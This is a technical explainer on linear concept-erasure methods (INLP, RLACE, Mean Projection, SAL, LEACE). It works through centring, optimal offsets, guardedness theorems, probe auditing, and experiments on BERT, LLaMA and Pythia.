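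Removing so many directions makes it hard to tell what a network used the concept for. In amnesic probing, researchers erase a concept from a network's activations and treat any drop in performance as a sign that the network relied on it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, ran INLP on a classifier that didn't use the erased concept. Its accuracy still fell over successive rounds, because the removed directions also contained features it needed for its main task. When *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated earlier experiments on BERT, INLP affected the model much more than mean projection or LEACE did, although all three sharply reduced probe accuracy.

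### RLACE

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues looked for the best direction directly, by setting up a game between two players. A linear predictor tries to predict the concept from projected activations, and an adversary chooses the projection that makes the predictor's loss as large as possible. For regression the answer is the formula above. For classification they found no formula, so their method, RLACE, alternates between the players:

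1. Hold the projection fixed and adjust the predictor to reduce its loss.
2. Hold the predictor fixed and adjust the projection matrix to increase that loss.
3. Move the matrix to the nearest one whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have the required sum. True projections have only eigenvalues of 0 and 1, and allowing values in between makes the optimisation easier.

At the end, they convert the matrix into a true projection. Training can oscillate, so they regularly test the current projection against a newly trained classifier and keep one that works.

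On the BERT biographies, where always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time, a single RLACE direction was enough:

| Edit | Directions removed | Accuracy at predicting gender | Accuracy at predicting profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| RLACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

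This undercuts the earlier conclusion that gender needs many directions. But RLACE did less damage than INLP even when both removed 100 directions, so the damage doesn't depend only on how many are removed.

RLACE has no offset in its projection and no intercept in its predictor. On uncentred data, the missing intercept could mislead the adversary. Removing the second coordinate of the original four points leaves the concept fully present, but the best predictor without an intercept still has a mean squared error of 0.99. Removing the first coordinate, which carries the concept, gives an error of 1, so the error is almost the same whether the concept is kept or erased. After centring, the error is 0 if the concept is kept and 1 if it is erased. In the BERT experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) first reduced the activations to 300 dimensions with principal component analysis, which normally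 subtracts the mean, so the data were probably centred anyway.

### Mean Projection and spectral attribute removal

Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose Mean Projection, which projects out μ₁ − μ₀. It needs one projection for a binary concept and n − 1 for n classes. This makes the class means equal, which the LEACE theorems later showed is enough to guarantee linear guardedness. On GloVe vectors with three classes, Mean Projection reduced linear accuracy to 34.1%, about the same as INLP's 34.9%.

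INLP's vectors matched human judgements of word similarity better, with a correlation of 0.489 against 0.373. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections after Mean Projection, so the gain seems to have little to do with gender.

Mean Projection projects activations onto a hyperplane that contains zero, with no offset or centring step. A difference of means is the same on raw and centred data, so omitting the centring step affects only the position of the edited activations.

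Spectral attribute removal (SAL) extends the idea to labels with several columns. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, proceed as follows:

1. Average the products xzᵀ over the dataset, where z is the label vector. With centred data, this gives the matrix of covariances between activations and labels.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the directions in activation space that covary most with the labels.
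3. Project out the first k of them.

SAL is equivalent to Mean Projection for a yes-or-no concept with a single label column. SAL also guarantees guardedness if k equals the rank of the covariance matrix.

Shao and colleagues assume "without loss of generality" that activations and labels have mean zero, and their algorithm has no offset. In this algorithm, the assumption affects the direction of the projection as well as its position. Suppose the four points are shifted so that their shared mean is (0, 10), and the labels have one column per class. Without centring, the two columns of the matrix are half the class means, (0.5, 5) and (−0.5, 5). The leading direction is then that of the shared mean, (0, 1), and projecting it out leaves the classes perfectly separable. Centring moves the concept direction, (1, 0), from second place to first.

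This may explain an odd result in the paper. On GloVe vectors, removing the first direction did not change a classifier's accuracy at predicting gender, and removing the second reduced it from 100% to 50.2%. With centred data and two classes, the covariance matrix has only one direction to remove, so removing the first should have been enough. Without centring, the first direction would capture the shared mean instead.

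### How far a projection moves the mean

Projecting out (1, 0) from the original four points sends (11, 1) and (9, 1) to (0, 1), and (11, −1) and (9, −1) to (0, −1). Both class means are now (0, 0), so the erasure has worked. But the shared mean has also moved, from (10, 0) to (0, 0). The mean squared edit is

(11² + 11² + 9² + 9²)/4 = 101.

For any unit vector w, the mean squared edit is the variance of w·x plus (w·μ)². Here the variance is 1 and (w·μ)² is 100, so about 99% of the mean squared edit comes from displacing the mean and is unrelated to the difference between the classes. If the shared mean were (0, 10), perpendicular to w, the projection would leave it in place and the mean squared edit would be 1.

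More rounds of projection usually move the mean activation further. If the removed directions were random relative to BERT's mean activation, projecting out 17 of 768 dimensions would move the mean by about 15% of its length, and projecting out 360 would move it by about 68%. Real concept directions aren't random, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

Using the intercept that INLP discards could have prevented the displacement in the four-point case. Projecting onto the classifier's boundary, instead of the parallel line through zero, replaces x with x − w(w·x + b)/(w·w). With w = (1, 0) and b = −10, the points move to (10, 1) and (10, −1). The class means become equal, and the mean squared edit is 1. The shared mean stays at (10, 0) because the classes are balanced, so the boundary passes through it.

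### Effects on later layers

Later layers learned their weights and biases on activations with the old mean. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds half the first coordinate to the second and subtracts 5, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. On the original four points, it is active exactly when the second coordinate is positive:

| Original activation | Original output | Output after projection through zero | Output after projection that keeps the mean |
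|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (9, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (11, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (9, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Projection through zero switches the neuron off for every input, although neither edit changes the second coordinate. An experimenter who saw the network perform worse might conclude that it had relied on the concept, when the edit had mostly removed a constant from the neuron's input.

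Normalisation can make this worse. RMSNorm divides each activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, so removing a large shared component enlarges everything else. For example, RMSNorm turns (11, 1) into about (1.41, 0.13). If the first coordinate is erased beforehand, it turns the resulting (0, 1) into about (0, 1.41), making the second coordinate about eleven times as large. In a real network, the size of such effects depends on how much of the mean lies along the erased direction. In Tuomi's experiment on Phi-2, removing the component along the mean changed predictions far more than an equal change in a random direction, which suggests that these effects can be serious.

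None of this matters much for the early papers' intended uses. On centred data Pμ is zero, so the projection doesn't move the mean. A constant shift also doesn't affect a linear classifier fitted after the projection, because the classifier's intercept absorbs it. In the neuron example, replacing −5 with 0 gives the same outputs as the edit that keeps the mean.

Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) refit the last layer after applying INLP in their classification experiments. In the method's code repository, *Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)*, Ravfogel also tells users that they must fine-tune the next linear layer when using the released BERT projection. Shao and colleagues warn that using projected activations without retraining the classifier can hurt performance.

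Amnesic probing doesn't allow this repair, because it feeds the edited activations straight back into a frozen network. Centring the data to fit the projection is enough there only if the experimenter adds the mean back afterwards.

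## Equal class means and the optimal offset: the LEACE theorems of 2023

An experimenter who projects a concept out of centred activations can add the mean back without restoring the concept. Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE* that adding a constant vector never restores it, and that adding the mean gives the smallest edit because it leaves the average activation unchanged. Both proofs are short, but they need an exact definition of erasure.

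### Linear guardedness

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell formally defined guardedness in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022). Roughly, activations guard a concept if no predictor of a chosen type can extract information about it. They measured information with cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises. Belrose and colleagues extended the definition to other losses.

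Let X be the activation of a random example and Z its label. A linear predictor outputs WX + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b contains one intercept per class. For a yes-or-no concept, a single score w·x + b is enough. A constant predictor has W = 0 and outputs b for every activation. The activations linearly guard the labels if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, whichever non-negative convex loss is used. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex.

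The four-point dataset has class 1 at (11, ±1) and class 0 at (9, ±1). With targets of +1 and −1, the best constant prediction is 0, which has a mean squared error of 1. The probe w = (1, 0), b = −10 fits the targets exactly, so the original points do not guard the labels. If an eraser moves the points to (10, 1) and (10, −1), each location has one example of each class. Predicting p at either location then gives squared errors of (1 − p)² and (−1 − p)², which average 1 + p². This average is lowest at p = 0, the best constant prediction, so the edited points guard the labels under squared error. The theorems below extend this result to every convex loss.

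The definition doesn't cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. For example, let class 1 have one-dimensional activations 0, 0 and 3, and let class 0 have 1, 1 and 1. Both classes have a mean of 1, and it will follow from this that the activations guard the labels. Yet the rule "class 1 if the activation is below 0.5" gets five of the six right. Least squares and logistic regression don't find this rule, because their best fit here is a constant. The definition doesn't cover AUROC either. As He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, equal means do not make every linear score useless for ranking, although the score of an optimally fitted logistic probe is constant and so has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data.

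### Equal means are enough

Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness is equivalent to each of these conditions:

- every class has the same mean activation
- every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with every label column
- every linear predictor has the same average output on every class

Researchers can therefore check averages instead of searching over all linear predictors and losses.

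To see why equal means are enough, take any linear predictor and any convex loss ℓ. Jensen's inequality extends the definition of convexity from two predictions to any number: the average loss is at least the loss at the average prediction. Within class z, the average prediction is Wμ_z + b, where μ_z is the mean of the class, so

average loss on class z ≥ ℓ(Wμ_z + b, z).

If every class has the same mean μ, the right-hand side is ℓ(Wμ + b, z), the loss of a predictor that outputs Wμ + b for every activation. Averaging over the classes shows that the original predictor does no better than this constant predictor, so it can't beat the best constant one.

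On the edited four points, for instance, the probe w = (0, 1), b = 0 predicts +1 at (10, 1) and −1 at (10, −1). Half of its predictions are wrong by 2, so its mean squared error is 2. It predicts 0 at the shared mean, (10, 0), and predicting 0 everywhere would reduce the mean squared error to 1.

This argument holds wherever the shared mean μ lies. A mean far from the origin changes the constant Wμ + b, but the best constant predictor is already optimized over all possible constants.

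### Guardedness requires equal means

To prove the converse, we assume that no linear predictor beats the best constant and show that the class means are equal. We only need cross-entropy loss for this, and the argument is simplest with two classes. For a logistic probe with score s = w·x + b, the derivative of the loss with respect to s is σ(s) − y, where y is 1 for class 1 and 0 for class 0.

Start from the best constant predictor, with w = 0. Two derivatives must then be zero:

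1. The derivative with respect to b is the average of σ(b) − y. It is zero when σ(b) = π₁, the fraction of examples in class 1. The best constant therefore predicts the class frequency.
2. The derivative with respect to w is the average of (σ(b) − y)x. Substituting σ(b) = π₁ gives π₁μ − π₁μ₁ = −π₁(μ₁ − μ), where μ is the mean of all the data.

If no choice of w lowers the loss, the derivative with respect to w must be zero too, so μ₁ = μ. The mean of class 0 must then also equal μ.

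If the class means differ, a small weight vector in the direction opposite to the derivative lowers the loss. On the original four points, the derivative is −½(11 − 10, 0) = (−0.5, 0), so a small positive weight on the first coordinate gives a lower loss than the constant predictor. The general proof in *LEACE* uses the same two steps for any number of classes. Equal means rule out an improvement under every convex loss, so activations that guard against probes trained with cross-entropy also guard against probes trained with any other convex loss.

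The first step needs the intercept. It lets the predictor match the class frequencies with w = 0, so any further improvement must come from a difference between the class means.

The covariance condition follows from a one-line identity. If Z_j is 1 for class j and 0 otherwise, then

Cov(X, Z_j) = π_j(μ_j − μ).

Since every class frequency π_j is positive, the covariance is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean. The derivative in the logistic argument is the negative of this covariance. For two classes, the covariance also equals π₀π₁(μ₁ − μ₀), which is ¼ × (2, 0) = (0.5, 0) for the four points.

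Fairness researchers call the condition on average outputs statistical parity. A linear predictor's average output on class z is Wμ_z + b, so equal class means give equal average outputs. Conversely, if every linear predictor has equal average outputs across classes, the class means must be equal, because they are the average outputs of the predictor that returns the activation itself.

### Why the offset drops out

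An affine eraser replaces X with PX + b. Covariance measures deviations from the mean, and adding b shifts every activation and the mean by the same amount, so

Cov(PX + b, Z) = P Cov(X, Z).

Whatever the offset b, the edited activations guard the labels if and only if P sends every column of Cov(X, Z) to zero. Equivalently, P must send all the class means to the same point. Adding b then moves that point without separating the means.

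On the four points, P must send (0.5, 0) to zero, so its first column must be zero. The matrix diag(0, 1) meets this condition because it sets the first coordinate to zero and keeps the second. It erases the concept equally well with an offset of (0, 0), (10, 0) or (−500, 3). Forgetting to add the mean back may damage the network's later computations, but the concept is still fully erased.

The same condition explains which of the earlier projections were guaranteed to work:

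- Mean Projection always guards, because for two classes every column of the covariance is a multiple of μ₁ − μ₀.
- Spectral attribute removal (SAL) guards if it removes as many directions as the covariance matrix's rank, because these directions then span all its columns.
- INLP has no such guarantee, because a classifier's weight vector need not be parallel to μ₁ − μ₀. This is why the concept survived the first round in the correlated example from the previous section.

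SAL works even on uncentred data if it removes enough directions. Without centring, the columns of its matrix are π₁μ₁ and π₀μ₀, and any subspace that contains both class means also contains their difference. The projection then usually removes one more direction from every activation than erasing the concept requires.

### The smallest edit

The guarantee alone allows very destructive edits. If P is the zero matrix, every activation becomes b, which erases the concept and everything else. Belrose and colleagues therefore look for the guarding map that minimizes the mean squared edit, the average of ‖PX + b − X‖².

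To find the best offset for a given P, write the activation as X = μ + X̃, where X̃ is the centred activation. The edit then splits into two parts:

PX + b − X = (PX̃ − X̃) + c, where c = Pμ + b − μ.

The first part varies between examples and averages to zero, while c is the same for all of them. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, 2(PX̃ − X̃)·c, which also averages to zero. What remains is

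mean squared edit = average of ‖PX̃ − X̃‖² + ‖c‖².

Only the second term contains b, and it can't be negative. The best choice makes it zero, which gives

b = μ − Pμ.

The vector c is the distance and direction that the edit moves the shared mean. The smallest edit therefore leaves the shared mean unchanged. The argument holds for any matrix P, so the same formula gives the best offset for Mean Projection or for a projection onto an unrelated subspace. If P keeps μ fixed, this offset is zero.

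On the four points, P = diag(0, 1) sends the shared mean (10, 0) to zero, so the best offset is b = (10, 0). With this offset, the edit moves every point by 1 along the first coordinate, so the mean squared edit is 1. Without the offset it was 101, and the difference of 100 is the squared length of the mean.

### Whitening and the LEACE formula

The best matrix P is less obvious, because the condition for guardedness determines only which directions P must send to zero, not which subspace the activations land on. The methods in the previous section all used orthogonal projections because an orthogonal projection sends a point to the nearest point of a given subspace, but a different subspace may be closer to the original activations.

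An example from an appendix of *LEACE* shows the difference. The first coordinate X₁ and the label Z are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The second coordinate is their sum, X₂ = X₁ + Z. This gives four equally likely cases:

| Activation | Label | After orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
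| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

All the information about the label is in X₂. The orthogonal projection sets X₂ to zero, so the mean squared change is the average of X₂², which is 2. LEACE replaces X₂ with X₁, which reduces the mean squared change to the average of Z², or 1. This removes the label information equally well because X₁ contains none. The shared mean is zero, so the best offset is zero in both cases, and the reduction comes entirely from the choice of matrix.

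Replacing X₂ with X₁ amounts to a regression, in which the eraser keeps the part of X₂ that is predictable from a coordinate unrelated to the concept. In general, each output coordinate of LEACE is the closest approximation to the original coordinate among all linear combinations of the activation's coordinates that have zero covariance with the labels. Since this holds for each coordinate separately, the same matrix is optimal however we weight the coordinates when measuring the size of the edit. Belrose and colleagues prove this optimality for every norm that comes from an inner product.

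The general formula uses whitening, a rescaling that makes the centred data uncorrelated with equal variance in all directions. In whitened data, two linear combinations are uncorrelated exactly when their weight vectors are perpendicular, so an orthogonal projection performs the regression. With W now standing for the whitening matrix, W⁺ for the matrix that undoes it, and Q for the orthogonal projection onto the columns of W Cov(X, Z), LEACE is

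r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

For the activation (1, 2) in the example, the steps are:

1. Centre: subtract μ, which is zero here, leaving (1, 2).
2. Whiten: multiply by W, which gives about (0.45, 1.34).
3. Project: keep only the part along the whitened covariance, which gives about (−0.45, 0.89).
4. Unwhiten: multiply by W⁺, which gives (0, 1).
5. Subtract: (1, 2) − (0, 1) = (1, 1).

The first four steps compute the part of the activation to remove, and the last step subtracts it from the original activation, not the centred one. The formula therefore includes the offset implicitly. Multiplying out gives r(x) = Px + μ − Pμ with P = I − W⁺QW, where μ − Pμ is again the optimal offset. An implementation that only applies P to centred data would leave out μ.

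For two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − d × w·(x − μ)/(w·d), where d = μ₁ − μ₀ and w = Σ⁻¹d.

The vector w is the direction of a least-squares probe fitted with an intercept. LEACE uses this probe to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, then removes that amount along d, the difference of means. Mean Projection uses d for both steps, and INLP uses w for both. The factor w·(x − μ) equals w·x − w·μ, which is a probe score with an intercept of −w·μ. For a yes-or-no concept, the eraser's offset therefore depends on the mean only through the number w·μ. On the original four points, w and d are both (2, 0), and the offset is d × (w·μ)/(w·d) = (2, 0) × 20/4 = (10, 0).

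Knowing each example's label can make a smaller edit possible. Belrose and colleagues call this version Oracle LEACE. For two classes, it subtracts the mean of the example's own class and adds the shared mean, so the mean squared edit is π₀π₁‖d‖². Ordinary LEACE estimates the label from the activation, and its mean squared edit is larger by a factor of 1/R², where R² is the share of the label's variance that the least-squares probe explains. If the probe explains a quarter of the variance, LEACE's mean squared edit is four times that of Oracle LEACE. In the four-point dataset the probe is perfect, so the two are equal.

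Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE's oblique matrix can lengthen a vector. When Belrose and colleagues erased a concept from every layer of a language model, activations in some models grew until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. They fixed this by mixing LEACE's matrix with SAL's whenever the erasure would have increased the total variance. The mixture still guards the labels, because any weighted average of two matrices that send the covariance to zero also sends it to zero.

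### How much each part saves

The correlated dataset from the previous section is the appendix example with its coordinates swapped and a shared mean of (10, 0) added. Class 1 is at (12, 1) and (10, −1), and class 0 is at (10, 1) and (8, −1). It therefore separates the benefit of the offset from that of whitening:

| Matrix | Mean squared edit without an offset | Mean squared edit with the optimal offset |
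|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | 102 | 2 |
| LEACE's oblique projection | 101 | 1 |

The offset saves 100 in both rows and whitening saves 1 in both columns. All four edits guard the labels.

These proportions are specific to the example. The offset reduces the mean squared change to the data by ‖μ − Pμ‖², so its benefit depends on how much of the shared mean the matrix removes. Whitening helps when the direction μ₁ − μ₀ is correlated with other directions in the data. With a small mean and strongly correlated coordinates, whitening would matter more.

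If the activations have zero mean and identity covariance, neither correction has any effect. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that, under these two assumptions, subtracting an activation's component along the concept direction is the optimal affine eraser. The shared means and outlier coordinates described earlier violate both assumptions in most networks.

Whitening also makes the edit independent of the coordinates' units. If we double one coordinate, apply LEACE and then halve that coordinate, we get the same edit as applying LEACE directly. Orthogonal projection generally gives a different edit, because stretching the data changes which directions are perpendicular. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove a similar result for repeated erasure that measures angles with the data's covariance. They add that if the change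 of coordinates includes a shift, the procedure must track the mean and adjust the probe's intercept to match.

### Choosing the reference point

The optimal offset leaves the shared mean fixed, but the shared mean depends on how common each class is. If 90% of the examples are from class 0 and 10% from class 1, the mean of the first coordinate is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 11 = 9.2. The best offset is then (9.2, 0) instead of (10, 0). The next table gives the mean squared edit for several choices, all with P = diag(0, 1):

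| First coordinate after the edit | Balanced classes | 90% class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no offset) | 101 | 85 |
| 9 (mean of class 0) | 2 | 0.4 |
| 9.2 (shared mean of the 90/10 data) | 1.64 | 0.36 |
| 10 (midpoint) | 1 | 1 |
| 11 (mean of class 1) | 2 | 3.6 |

Both classes land on the same point in every row, so the guarantee holds. With the optimal offset for the unbalanced data, class 0 moves by 0.2 and class 1 by 1.8, because minimising the average edit puts most of the change on the rarer class. If the rare examples matter most, such as a few deceptive answers among many honest ones, a researcher might reasonably prefer the midpoint and accept a larger average edit.

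Class frequencies affect the offset more than the matrix. P must remove the directions along which the class means differ, and these don't depend on how common each class is. For a binary concept whose classes have the same covariance, LEACE's matrix doesn't change with class frequencies. In that case, a researcher who fits an eraser on balanced data can keep P and recompute only b = μ − Pμ from activations in the intended setting. This requires no labels, because μ is the average of all activations.

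A theorem in *Measurement-Gated Provenance Attenuation for Frozen EEG Representations* (Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives another view of the choice. EEG recordings differ between devices, and the method removes signs of the device from a network's representation of a recording. It moves each representation until a fixed score reaches a target value. In the simplest case the expected squared movement is proportional to

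(variance of the score) + (mean score − target)².

The target plays the same role as the offset, and the mean is again the choice that gives the smallest mean squared change. Aimoldin and colleagues also prove that all targets preserve the same information, because the results differ only by a reversible shift. Without retraining, a classifier may still respond differently to the shifted values.

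Their method also lets the target depend on the coordinates that it leaves unchanged. The best target is then the average score given those coordinates. In the appendix example, the average of X₂ given X₁ is X₁, so the edit is the same as LEACE's and has half the loss of using zero for every example. In an experiment on EEG data, a single fixed target required 2.7 times as much movement as targets that depended on the unchanged coordinates.

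### Auditing an eraser

To audit an eraser, a researcher usually fits a new probe to the edited activations and checks whether it can still predict the concept. The probe needs an intercept because linear guardedness is a claim about predictors that have one. In the earlier example of four balanced points, a least-squares probe without an intercept was right only 50% of the time, even on unedited data.

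A small change in class frequencies makes the failure complete. Let 45% of the examples be from class 1 and 55% from class 0, and leave the four locations unchanged. With targets of +1 and −1, the average product of target and first coordinate is

0.45 × 11 − 0.55 × 9 = 4.95 − 4.95 = 0.

This average is also zero for the second coordinate. Least squares and logistic regression without an intercept therefore both return w = 0. Every activation gets the same score, so AUROC is exactly 0.5 and the audit result indicates perfect erasure, even though the data hasn't been changed. A probe with an intercept classifies every example correctly.

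Such a fit returns zero weights when π₁μ₁ = π₀μ₀, whereas guardedness requires μ₁ = μ₀. The two conditions agree if the classes are balanced, but accuracy can mislead even then, as the 50% result shows. With unbalanced classes, a probe without an intercept can also suggest a leak where there is none. Suppose an eraser has moved both class means to (10, 0), and 90% of the examples are from class 0. The probe learns a negative weight on the first coordinate, predicts class 0 every time and reaches 90% accuracy. The right baseline is the best constant predictor, which is also correct 90% of the time. Against a baseline of 50%, the same result would look like a serious leak.

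As with any probe, auditors should leave the intercept unpenalised and shouldn't rely on centring to replace it.

### From the fitting data to new data

The theorems apply to whichever distribution supplies the means and covariances, which in practice is a finite dataset. After erasure, the class means are equal on this dataset, apart from rounding, but only approximately equal on new data.

Testing a probe on the same data used to fit it and the eraser doesn't show that the erasure generalises. He and colleagues erased attributes such as high cheekbones from the embeddings of face photographs, using four image models and 85 pairs of attributes (one to erase and one to keep). The linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data in every case. On photographs of new people, linear probes trained on separate data averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model. This small leak remained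 even though each eraser was fitted on about 93,000 photographs. Testing on new data doesn't reveal the leak if the probe was fitted on the same sample as the eraser, because the probe then has zero weights and an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on any data. Jin and colleagues describe this result as only an "algebraic sanity check".

An eraser fitted on a small dataset leaves much more of the concept behind. Jin and colleagues tested Mean Projection on synthetic activations with 1,024 independent coordinates, where the sign of the first coordinate determined the class. Removing that one coordinate would have erased the concept completely. They estimated the difference of means from samples of different sizes, projected it out and trained a fresh probe on other data. The fresh probe's AUROC was 0.881 when the eraser was fitted on 100 examples and 0.572 when it was fitted on 8,000.

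Random error in the other 1,023 coordinates explains this. With 100 examples, the error in each coordinate is small, but the combined error is about four times as long as the true difference between the classes. This puts the estimated direction about 76 degrees from the right one, compared with about 24 degrees for 8,000 examples. He and colleagues derive a matching rule for LEACE. After whitening, the squared distance between the class means on new data scales with d/n, the number of coordinates divided by the number of fitting examples, so doubling the dataset roughly halves it.

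Sampling error in the offset is less serious. If the estimated mean is off by a vector e, the edit moves the true mean by e − Pe, which adds ‖e − Pe‖² to the mean squared edit. On the four points, an error of 0.1 in the first coordinate adds 0.01. The error doesn't affect whether the class means are equal, because b cancels when one mean is subtracted from another, so the leaks on new data come from errors in P.

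The distinction also helps when the new data are of a different kind. If the shared mean moves but the difference between the class means stays the same, as might happen between prose and computer code, the old eraser still erases the concept. Its offset will be wrong and will shift activations more than necessary, but the researcher can correct it with unlabelled examples. If the difference between the class means points in a new direction, changing the offset won't restore the erasure, and the researcher needs new labels to refit P.

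A sound audit therefore needs at least three separate datasets: one to fit the eraser, one to train the probe and one to test it. Both experiments used such a split. He and colleagues also kept all photographs of the same person in one dataset. Otherwise, near-identical images in different datasets could have made the erasure look more reliable than it was.

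## What the erasure experiments show, and what equal means leave behind

The theorems behind LEACE concern probes, but people usually erase a concept to change or test what a larger model does. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues removed gender from biographies to make a classifier fairer, and removed part-of-speech information from language models to see how much the models depend on it.

### Gender in BERT biographies

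The first experiment used short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. A frozen BERT model turned each biography into one activation from its last layer, and a logistic regression predicted the profession from that activation. LEACE reduced the accuracy of gender probes to chance with a small edit. INLP did not come close to this result, while RLACE did but took roughly a hundred times as much computing time as LEACE.

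Belrose and colleagues measured gender bias by the true-positive-rate gap. For nurses, this is the share of female nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses, minus the same share for male nurses. They combined the gaps for all professions by taking their root mean square.

| Activations and classifier | Profession accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE, classifier not refitted | 77.3% | 0.084 |
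| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Before refitting, LEACE lowered accuracy by two points and removed more than half of the gap. The correlation between the gap and the share of women in each profession also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting recovered less than a point of accuracy and brought back about two thirds of the gap that LEACE had removed.

The benefit also seems to depend on the setup. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, ran a similar test on a BERT model they had fine-tuned to predict professions. The gap was 14.2 percentage points before erasure, 12.1 after LEACE and 13.1 after refitting. Ravfogel and colleagues had concluded in 2022 that the link between this gap and a probe's ability to predict gender "is not clear cut".

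### Why the gap can return

If the mean representations of women and men are equal, every linear score has the same average for both groups. This does not guarantee a true-positive-rate gap of zero, because that gap compares women and men within a single profession.

He and colleagues prove that the two requirements conflict whenever the concept and the task are associated. Suppose women and men had the same mean activation within each profession, m₁ for nurses and m₀ for everyone else. If a fraction π_F of women and π_M of men are nurses, the overall means for women and men differ by

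(π_F − π_M)(m₁ − m₀).

If nursing is more common among women, this is zero only when m₁ = m₀, and then no linear probe can tell nurses from anyone else. An eraser that makes the overall means equal must therefore either remove the linear information about profession or leave a difference between women and men within some profession. This may be why the gap came back, since a refitted classifier makes fuller use of the remaining profession signal.

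He and colleagues found such differences in practice. In all four image models, the erased attributes of face photographs were still detectable after LEACE within groups that shared a task label. The more strongly an attribute was associated with the task, the more an audit of the whole dataset differed from an audit within groups.

The proposed alternative, TC-LEACE, makes the means equal within each task group instead. In a test on chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which treats that condition. TC-LEACE recovered most of the linear task performance lost under LEACE, while leakage within each diagnosis stayed close to LEACE's. It isn't designed to remove what can be inferred about the tube from the diagnosis itself.

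### Concept scrubbing

Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE for amnesic probing, which tests how much a network relies on a concept by erasing it. They first erased part-of-speech tags from BERT, one layer at a time. LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. INLP, which removes many more dimensions, had its largest effect at layer 6.

A network can recompute a concept after a single edit. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer:

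1. Collect the activations that enter the first layer, along with their labels.
2. Fit LEACE to them, including its offset, and apply the edit.
3. Run the edited activations through the layer.
4. Fit a new eraser to the results, and continue in this way to the last layer.

The order matters because each edit changes the means at later layers. In the four-point dataset, class 1 is at (11, ±1) and class 0 is at (9, ±1). Suppose a neuron in the next layer outputs the first coordinate minus 10, or zero if that is negative. On the original points it outputs 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. LEACE moves every first coordinate to 10, so the neuron outputs 0 every time. An eraser fitted on the unedited network would still use 0.5 as its reference point and would needlessly shift all the outputs from 0 to 0.5. Its matrix can also be wrong, because earlier edits can change the directions in which the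 class means differ.

Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from seven language models by editing each layer's input just after normalisation. They fitted the erasers on about 4 million tokens of text like the models' training data and tested on another 4 million. As a control, they projected out random subspaces with as many dimensions as LEACE removes. The results are in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The last column is for a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

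| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
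| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing part-of-speech information with LEACE harms the models a great deal, while random erasure has almost no effect, so the models seem to rely heavily on that information. SAL does more harm than LEACE in every model, and Belrose and colleagues conclude that an experimenter with only SAL would have overestimated this reliance.

LEACE may also overestimate how much a model relies on part-of-speech information. In three of the four Pythia models, the scrubbed network predicts worse than token frequencies alone. A network that had lost only part-of-speech information could still use those frequencies, so some of the damage probably comes from frozen layers receiving activations unlike any in training.

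### What the results say about the offset

It's tempting to read the gap between LEACE and SAL as the benefit of adding the mean back. But SAL differs from LEACE in two ways, since it lacks both the offset and the whitening. To separate the two, an experimenter would need all four combinations:

| Matrix | No offset | Offset μ − Pμ |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | SAL | not tested |
| LEACE's oblique projection | not tested | LEACE |

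On LLaMA 7B, LEACE raises the loss by 1.04 bits per byte and SAL raises it by 2.55. The difference of 1.51 could come mostly from the offset, mostly from the whitening, or from an interaction between them.

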